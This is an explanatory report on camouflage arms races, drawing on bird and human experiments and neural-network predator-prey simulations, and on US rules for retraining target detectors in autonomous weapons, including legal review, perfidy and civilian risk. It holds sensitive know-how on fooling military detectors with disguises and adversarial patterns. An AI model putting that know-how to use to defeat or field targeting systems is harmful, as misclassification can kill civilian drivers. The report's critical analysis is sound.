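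Nobody redesigned the masks each time the software improved. Ngan and colleagues noted in July 2020 that some masks were marketed as a way to thwart face recognition, but they tested only plain colours. The developers of Fawkes took nine months to release a version updated for newer networks, whereas a truck's crew could repaint their vehicle in an afternoon.

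## Predators, prey and simulated co-evolution

Nobody has published a military record of how a disguise and a detector changed over many rounds. Biologists have studied something similar by letting birds hunt for pictures of prey on a screen, where a program can breed a new generation every day.

### Blue jays and digital moths

Blue jays in eastern North America eat moths that rest by day on tree trunks, camouflaged against the bark. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, replaced the moths with patterned grey triangles about 6 millimetres high on a grainy computer background. A string of 117 bytes served as each virtual moth's genes and determined its pattern.

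Every day, four captive jays searched for 200 moths. Each moth appeared once, alone, to one jay, and half the trials showed only the background. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet. If it found nothing, it pecked a green circle to start the next trial.

A program then bred the next 200 moths by combining the genes of two parents and adding random mutations. A moth that the jays had overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average detected one, and among detected moths, those that took longer to find had a slightly better chance. Bond and Kamil continued for 100 generations and ran the experiment three times from the same starting population.

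Patterns can also drift without any predator, so the researchers simulated two sets of 200 control lines. In one set, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, the program favoured moths that were hard to see, based on the jays' average performance, but gave no advantage to unusual ones.

The hunted moths became harder to find. An index of how closely their greys matched the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The index also drifted upwards in the lines without selection, but all three hunted lines ended significantly higher. The hunted moths also became more varied, with the measure of variety rising from 0.27 to 0.53. All three hunted lines were more varied than the lines bred only to be hard to see, and two were also more varied than the lines without selection.

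The moths hunted by real jays were more varied, but they matched the background less well than the moths bred only to be hard to see. An unusual moth could survive the jays even if its camouflage was mediocre.

The jays kept up with the moths. Their accuracy rose and fell about every ten generations, but its average hardly changed over the 100 generations of each run. Bond and Kamil think the jays concentrated on a few visual features until moths with those features became scarce, and then had to learn others. The researchers couldn't check this directly, because the patterns varied continuously and there were no distinct types to count. In their earlier work with fixed types of moth, similar swings had followed the rise and fall of each type.

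### Why an unusual pattern helps

Searching for several different things at once is hard, so a predator tends to look for the features of the prey it has been finding. Biologists call this a searching image. It makes the predator better at finding common prey and more likely to overlook the rest.

To test for it, Bond and Kamil compared each moth with the last one a jay had found. The jays found 76% of the moths with the best camouflage, and they missed more of those that differed from the previous find. They found around 90% of the easier moths, and differing from the previous find had no significant effect on whether those were found. Being unusual therefore protected only moths that were already hard to see.

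The advantage of variety follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a hunter finds a share *a* of the prey with the pattern it is looking for and a smaller share *b* of all other prey. If a share *p* of the prey has that pattern, the hunter finds

*b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

of all prey. The hunter does best by looking for the commonest pattern. With invented values of 90% for *a* and 50% for *b*, it finds 90% of the prey if they all look alike, 70% if there are two equally common patterns and 58% if there are five. Prey with a rarer pattern survive more often, so that pattern spreads until it is no longer rare.

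A mixture of patterns isn't always best. In an earlier experiment, Bond and Kamil introduced a new type of moth that the jays rarely found, and it took over the population and drove the other types extinct. If an army had a pattern that the enemy's software could not learn, it should put that pattern on every vehicle. Variety is useful when the other side can eventually learn any of the patterns available.

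### Which camouflage people learn to find

A pattern that is hard to find the first time may be easy to learn. *Defeating Crypsis* (Troscianko, Lown and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 420 people, who searched photographs of oak bark for triangular "moths" and touched each one they found.

Some targets matched the bark but had no dark markings at the edge. Others had disruptive patterns, with markings that touched the edge and broke up the outline. Both kinds came in several levels of contrast. Other targets had a single white or green spot, which might draw attention away from the outline. Each target had its own pattern, so nobody could memorize one.

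High-contrast disruptive targets were generally the hardest to find. The researchers measured learning by how much faster people became from one screen to the next, and differences in learning depended on how people encountered the targets.

| What each person saw | People | Differences in learning |
|---|---|---|
| One type only | 180 | None |
| Four types together on each screen | 40 | Both high-contrast types learned faster than low-contrast matching |
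| Five types, one at a time | 80 | None |
| Two types, one at a time | 120 | High-contrast disruptive perhaps learned faster than low-contrast matching; white spot learned more slowly; green spot no different |

Bold markings therefore seem to hide a target well at first but give people something to look for later. Even so, the high-contrast disruptive targets were still the hardest to find at the end of the four-type test. Troscianko and colleagues expect low-contrast matching to catch up eventually, but that extrapolates beyond the 20 screens each person saw. The "perhaps" in the last row marks a result that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

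When people saw five types in random order, they may have looked for any triangle instead of a particular kind of marking. That would explain why they learned no type faster than another. It would also limit the value of mixed patterns, because a hunter who ignores the markings and learns the shape can find every type.

Each session took less than about 15 minutes. People improved at finding every type, whereas a true searching image would have made them worse at some. A later review, *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, reports that disruptive patterns can interfere with searching images. This is compatible with the faster learning in 2013, because that came from high contrast, whether or not the pattern was disruptive.

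The striped Russian trucks are probably closest to the extreme-contrast targets, which used the lightest and darkest tones in the picture. People found the extreme version of the matching pattern sooner than the low-contrast one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect zebra stripes to hide a truck from a human operator, but it didn't test software.

### Simulations in which both sides learn

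The moths evolved, while the jays only learned from experience. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) simulates 400 prey and 40 predators, and both populations evolve. The prey are discs with computer-generated textures, placed on photographs of scenes such as gravel or fallen leaves. Each predator is a neural network that estimates the position of the most visible disc.

At each step, the program puts three randomly chosen prey on part of a photograph and shows it to three predators. If the best guess lands on a prey's disc, that prey dies, and the program replaces it with a mutated combination of the other two. If all three predators miss, all three prey survive. The least accurate predator can starve if it misses and has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 attempts. A slightly altered copy of another predator then replaces it. Each predator also trains during its life on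 up to 500 of the pictures it has seen.

A typical run has 12,000 steps and takes about three and a half hours on a laptop. To measure the prey's progress, Reynolds tested them against a copy of the original predator that never learned anything new. In two runs on redwood litter, the prey improved rapidly at evading it until about step 5,000, then slowly after that.

In a successful run, the prey evade this frozen predator more than about 60% of the time on average, while the evolving predators typically fail only 15% to 30% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the evolving predators can hit any of three discs and the program removes those that fail too often. Still, it suggests that continued training prevented most of the decline in performance seen in the frozen predator. Reynolds had no fixed set of pictures for measuring the predators' progress, so we can't tell from his results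 which side improved more.

The two redwood runs differed only in their random starting numbers, but they reached similar scores with quite different patterns. A defender who knows the landscape therefore still can't predict which pattern the enemy will use. Some landscapes were much harder to hide in. Where the photographs had large areas of yellow, green or black, a run might succeed only a third or half of the time. A truck is similarly hard to hide when it drives from a wood onto an open road.

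Talas, Fennell and colleagues (2019), in *CamoGAN*, used just two neural networks. The generator paints a triangular target, and the discriminator judges whether a picture contains one. Adapted to this task, the standard formula for such a pair is:

min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Here *x* is a picture of bare background, *G*(*z*) is a picture with a painted target made from random input *z*, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture has no target. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds of picture apart and the generator to make them indistinguishable. In theory, training can reach an equilibrium where *D* is one half for every picture, which means that the discriminator is only guessing whether a target is present.

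Talas and colleagues trained ten such pairs and saved patterns at five stages between 500 and 10,000 steps, according to UCLA Deep Vision's *CamoNet* (2024), a student project that built on their work. People then searched for the triangles and took longest to find those with patterns from late in training, so patterns developed against software also worked against people. These late patterns also beat two established ways of designing camouflage.

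The students' own system hid cat shapes in pictures of rainforest, with mixed success. The generator kept reusing a few templates and changing the colours to suit each scene. A detector could probably learn those templates much faster than it could learn the varied moths the jays hunted.

The same kind of contest can also improve a detector. Chunming He (2023) and seven co-authors built a generator that makes the hidden objects in training pictures harder to find while the detector stays fixed. The generator then stays fixed while the detector trains on the new pictures. They report that this training improved existing detectors of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects.

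### Whether the contest settles

*Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (2026) describes a mathematical model with two types of prey and two types of predator, each suited to a different type of prey. When the first type of prey is common, its predator multiplies and the prey declines. The second type of prey then has the advantage because its predator is still rare. As this second type spreads, its predator multiplies, and the advantage returns to the first type.

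Such a cycle depends on the first predator becoming rare. A detector whose training set still includes old images recognises old patterns, so crews would have to keep inventing new ones.

The lead also alternates between sides in simulations without camouflage. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), software controls attackers and defenders, and both learn. If the attackers go around the side, the defenders learn to spread out. That gives the attackers a reason to advance one behind another, and the defenders then have to concentrate their efforts. The defenders' survival time rose and fell throughout training. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), one group of language models sets problems for another, and the lead alternated between the two groups. These tasks differ too much from finding trucks to show how long each lead would last in a war.

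When one side in *Co-Evolving Complexity* stopped adapting, the other side's progress soon stalled. *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) shows something similar in simulated flocks that evolve to escape a predator that always hunts the same way. Within each trial, the prey's ways of moving became more alike over 30 generations. If an army's approval rules prevent it from updating its detector, the enemy also faces a fixed opponent and may need only one good disguise.

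### What carries over to vehicles

Mixed patterns look like the most useful idea for an army, though they would work mainly by slowing a detector's learning. A jay has trouble looking for several patterns at once, but a detector can check the same picture for every pattern it has learned.

Suppose developers need 1,000 varied images of a pattern, and drones supply 200 useful images of painted trucks a day. If all the trucks have the same pattern, collecting enough images takes five days. If they have five equally common patterns, each appears in about 40 images a day and takes 25 days. The two designs on Russian trucks may already cause a small delay of this kind, even if nobody planned it. The delay would be shorter if training on one pattern helped the detector recognise the others.

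Unlike the jays, drones can share data, which weakens the protection a pattern gets from being rare. If one truck in 100 has the pattern and a drone films 20 trucks a day, it will film the pattern about once every five days. A fleet of 200 drones will film it about 40 times a day, and developers can apply what they learn from those images to every drone in one update.

Armies can also plan how a new pattern is introduced. A new type of moth starts out rare, which gives jays time to encounter it before it spreads. An army could paint hundreds of trucks out of sight and bring them all out on the first morning of an offensive. The pattern would be common while still unfamiliar, and its advantage could last for most of a retraining cycle.

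However, the program that bred the moths had an exact record of which ones the jays had missed. An army rarely knows why a truck survived, so its camouflage would probably improve much more slowly than the moths' did.

The experiments also used the same kind of image throughout, but an army can switch to thermal cameras, which may make five different paint patterns look almost the same.

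## Rules for weapons that face an adapting enemy

A strike drone that detects a target where there is none, as the blue jays sometimes did when they pecked at an empty background, can kill a truck driver. The United States has published its policy on weapons that use software to select or attack targets, Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can check what it requires when engineers retrain a detector because an enemy has changed its camouflage.

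### Which version is in force

The latest public text appears to be the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 rules may already be out of date.

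The directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks. He warned that a foreign enemy might trigger an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", and that American forces could lose access to bases or airspace as a result.

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, rank them and point them out to the operator. But an operator can't select "T-72 tanks", because a type of tank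 doesn't count as a specific group.

If US forces used the Hornet as Brave1 describes, with a person authorising every strike on a chosen truck, it would presumably count as semi-autonomous. The mode the Azov officer described, in which software can run the whole attack, would make it autonomous. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons don't. Both kinds need testing and legal review.

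The directive covers software only if it is part of a weapon system. A detector that only tells analysts where to look, as Desert Sentry's might, could therefore fall outside the directive, even if a strike later depends on the detector's report. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

### What the directive requires when something changes

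The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version adds that these adversaries will be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers have to consider what an enemy could plausibly do with paint, nets or dummies. But testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon functioned as anticipated, and now it only has to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre called this a softer requirement in his comments for CNAS (2023). It is arguably also more realistic, since no test can ensure that a detector will work against a disguise nobody has thought of yet.

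The directive lists decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. An attack on a convincing inflatable tank could therefore count as a failure even if the detector worked as trained.

After the first round of operational tests, any further change to a weapon must be tested appropriately to make sure critical safety features haven't degraded. Changes made through machine learning have no separate rule, so a retrained detector must meet the same requirement as any other software update. The Pentagon's test director decides how the requirement applies, and the directive sets no minimum number of tests.

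A weapon may also need new tests when its software hasn't changed. The armed services have to monitor the weapon's surroundings as well as its design, and identify when a change in either calls for more testing. This is a sensible rule for camouflage, because once the enemy has put tyres on its bombers, tests on bare bombers no longer show how well the same detector will do.

Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon again after larger changes, when its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Whether retraining requires another senior review depends heavily on how broadly they worded that approval. If they approved a weapon for "military trucks in any paint", developers could presumably retrain it on stripes and then on swirls without another review, but if they approved it for green trucks, retraining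 it on stripes might require one.

The Pentagon doesn't reveal how it applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still disclosed little. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether retraining a detector has ever led to a second senior review.

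An army that doesn't monitor a detector after deployment is unlikely to notice when a new disguise defeats it, and an audit suggests that monitoring may be a weak point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

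### A new version every week

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, senior reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast retraining is thus partly a safety measure, because it shortens the time a weapon with a known fault stays in use.

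Testing each version in the time available is difficult. If developers released a new detector every seven days and each one needed a ten-day legal review, they would release the next version before the troops received the current one.

A regression test can save time. Engineers run every new version of a program on the same fixed set of cases to check that it still handles them. For a truck detector, the set could consist of stored pictures of civilian trucks, buses and ambulances. A new version would fail if it flagged more of them than the old one. The directive doesn't use the term, but it calls for automated testing tools "whenever feasible" to check that safety features still work after a change.

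The number of pictures needed is manageable. If a detector flags none of *n* independent pictures of civilian vehicles, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such vehicles is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it flags fewer than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 pictures with no false alarms. A computer can probably process them in minutes, and the developers can reuse them the following week.

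But that repeated use gradually spoils the test. Developers who see the results every week will keep the changes that happen to suit those 3,000 pictures, so the scores may improve while performance on the road doesn't. An independent team could keep the pictures secret and replace some of them regularly. The set would also need new pictures whenever the season or the local traffic changed, and it could never include disguises the enemy hasn't invented yet. It also doesn't test how operators respond to the detector's reports, which takes slower trials with people and aircraft.

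A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 moves towards automated testing by connecting operational evaluations with the automated systems that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Similar records for a detector would help investigators find out which pictures it was trained on before a mistaken strike. However, the instruction covers software in general, and much of its advice on AI concerns computer code. Reviewers would learn almost nothing from reading a retrained detector's millions of changed parameters the way they read changed lines of code.

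Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, and a commander whose request is refused must get a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

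It is unclear whether retraining a detector counts as a material change. Even if the drone, camera and gun stay the same, adding only 500 training pictures could change what the weapon fires at, and developers have to test the new version to know whether it creates a new risk. A quick regression test after every retraining, followed by a full review if the results get worse, would fit the memo's wording and still catch some dangerous changes.

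The Pentagon also wants competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous weapons survive. The officials in charge of Project Agincourt, its programme to speed up their adoption, wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises can provide good evidence because the organisers know which trucks were military. Combat is a much poorer test of false alarms, because after a strike on a road deep in enemy territory, the attacker may have only a few seconds of video and no way to inspect the wreck.

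### When military trucks look civilian

The danger retraining poses to civilians depends on the disguise. Ordinary delivery trucks don't have zebra stripes all over their bodies and tyres, so learning to recognise those stripes should rarely make a detector flag civilian traffic. The danger is much greater if an army paints its trucks white, adds a bakery's logo or buys used civilian trucks.

At first, the detector misses the disguised trucks. Analysts identify some of them by other means, perhaps by following them to an ammunition depot, and label their pictures "military truck". The detector is then retrained to use whatever distinguishes these pictures from the rest. This may be a useful difference, such as an extra antenna. But if the collection contains few ordinary white trucks, the detector may learn to classify white trucks as military. It will then flag real bakery trucks, and operators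 will attack some of them.

Retraining can also reinforce the error. If developers treat every target an operator approved as a correctly labelled example, a bakery truck that a drone destroyed by mistake will enter the training data as a military truck. The next version will then classify bakery trucks as military with higher confidence.

De Cubber's warning about military and school buses concerns the same problem. The two kinds of bus have much the same shape, and a detector may tell them apart mainly by colour. If soldiers repaint their buses, developers can train the detector to ignore colour, but it then loses the cue that protected school buses.

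The table gives invented figures for one week on a road used by 1,000 civilian trucks and 100 military trucks, 50 of which are disguised as civilian.

| Detector (invented figures) | Plain military trucks flagged (of 50) | Disguised military trucks flagged (of 50) | Civilian trucks flagged (of 1,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 45 | 5 | 10 | 83% |
| After retraining | 45 | 40 | 200 | 30% |

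Recall on military trucks rises from 50% to 85%, but the detector flags 190 more civilian trucks to find 35 more military ones. In the earlier example of repainted vehicles, changing the confidence threshold caused a similar loss of precision, but here the developers have left the threshold unchanged. If the disguise were perfect, no amount of training on the same kind of picture would help, because a detector that flagged 80% of the disguised trucks would also flag about 80% of the civilian trucks they imitated.

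RFE/RL reports that drones in occupied Ukraine have destroyed trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. It doesn't report that software mistook any civilian truck for a military one. Restrictions on non-essential traffic in Kherson region may have reduced how many civilians are at risk, but trucks carrying food presumably still have to use the roads. Some will be hard to tell from army trucks even when neither is disguised, because KamAZ sells trucks to both the army and civilian firms.

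Reports of strikes that hit civilians often leave the role of software unclear. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The article doesn't attribute the strike to AI, so it isn't evidence of a detector's mistake. People make such errors without software, as Haun did when he bombed a barn in Kosovo because of real tank tracks.

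An enemy might even welcome the error, because pictures of burnt bakery trucks are useful propaganda. Gallego's warning about deliberately triggered incidents would apply to an army that disguised a few of its trucks as bakery trucks mainly to provoke attacks on real ones. Civilian drivers can do little to protect themselves, since they don't know what the detector has learned.

### Ruses and perfidy

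The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Article 37 permits ruses of war and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. Stripes on trucks, tyres on bombers and inflatable tanks are therefore lawful in themselves. They mislead the enemy about what is there without leading the enemy to believe that the law protects it.

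The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. One of the article's examples is pretending to be a civilian. Soldiers who drove up to a checkpoint in a bakery truck and shot the guards would be a clear case.

A military truck disguised as a bakery truck only to carry ammunition past a drone is harder to classify. Its crew pretends to be civilian but doesn't use the disguise to kill, injure or capture anyone, so on a narrow reading of Article 37 this isn't perfidy. The disguise still endangers real bakery trucks, and Article 58 requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

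The drafters in 1977 had no reason to consider whether misleading a detector counts as misleading a person. An adversarial pattern might make a detector label a tank "school bus", although anyone looking at the picture can see a tank. The tank's crew could argue that the pattern is ordinary camouflage because it misled no person about the tank's status. The other side could reply that its commander relied on the label, so the pattern misled him through his software. It is unclear which argument a court would accept, but the second is stronger if the commander never saw the picture.

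An attacker's legal duties still apply when the enemy is disguised. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and if they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A high confidence score doesn't remove that doubt, because it measures only resemblance. A detector also can't identify a truck's cargo, which matters because a privately owned truck can be a lawful target if it is full of shells, and an old army truck normally isn't one if it now delivers bread.

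### Does a retrained detector need a new legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It doesn't define when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. The US directive is broader on this point, since it requires a legal review for the intended "modification" of a weapon as well as for its purchase. A literal reading of "modification" could include every retraining.

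A full review every week would add little if developers had only added pictures of striped army trucks, because the lawyers would be answering the same question about the same kind of target. But teaching a detector to select trucks that look civilian deserves a new review, even if only the training pictures changed, because it affects whether the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. For an autonomous weapon, it would probably also require new senior approval, since the enemy's countermeasures would differ substantially from those the officials had considered.

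The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A disguise that suddenly defeats a detector during a war might prompt a request for a waiver.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

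Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks said the new mandate would help determine which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. The article also quotes Human Rights Watch, which accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

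None of these accounts mentions a decision on weapons whose software changes after fielding, or any state's position on whether to review a detector again after retraining. The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest. According to Anews, it wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

A weapon that altered its own detector during a mission would very likely count as "unpredictable", because nobody could have tested the altered version. A detector that people retrain and test between missions is easier to justify. Its behaviour is predictable as long as the targets and traffic resemble the test pictures, but the enemy is trying to prevent that. The experts could therefore require states to stop using a detector once its tests no longer match conditions on the ground, even if nobody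 has changed the software.

### What the operator can still check

Governments often answer concerns about these weapons by pointing to the human operator, as Brave1 did. A Pentagon official similarly told Bloomberg, in the article that NDTV republished, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

US policy is less strict than that assurance. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this doesn't require a human in the loop. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The NDTV article also reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas but doesn't supply the ethical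 guidelines it calls for.

How much protection human approval of each strike provides depends on what the operator can see. Operators are good at checking a detector that has learned to recognise stripes, because they can recognise a striped army truck themselves. They are much worse at checking one that has learned to find disguised trucks, because they see an ordinary white truck where the software marks a military one. Operators who accept such alerts leave the decision to the software, but rejecting them all makes the retraining pointless.

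In the invented example, the retrained detector flags 240 civilian-looking trucks a week, and only 40 of them are military. An operator who approved every alert would attack five civilian trucks for every disguised military one. A careful operator who wrongly approved only one in 20 of the flagged civilian trucks would still make ten mistaken attacks a week. Before retraining, the same operator with the same error rate would have made one every two weeks.

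An operator deciding whether to strike a truck would learn more from new evidence than from another look at the same picture. This could include where the truck had come from, whether it had stopped at a depot and how often the detector had been wrong about similar trucks. Gathering this evidence takes time, and the truck may get away. But if only the software's label suggests that the truck is military, the operator has no independent grounds for approving the strike.

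An army can measure how well its operators perform this check. During an exercise, it could mix recordings of known civilian trucks into the alerts, at the speed and workload operators face in combat, and count how many the operators approve as targets. It could repeat the exercise with each major new version of the targeting system to see whether retraining had put more civilians at risk.
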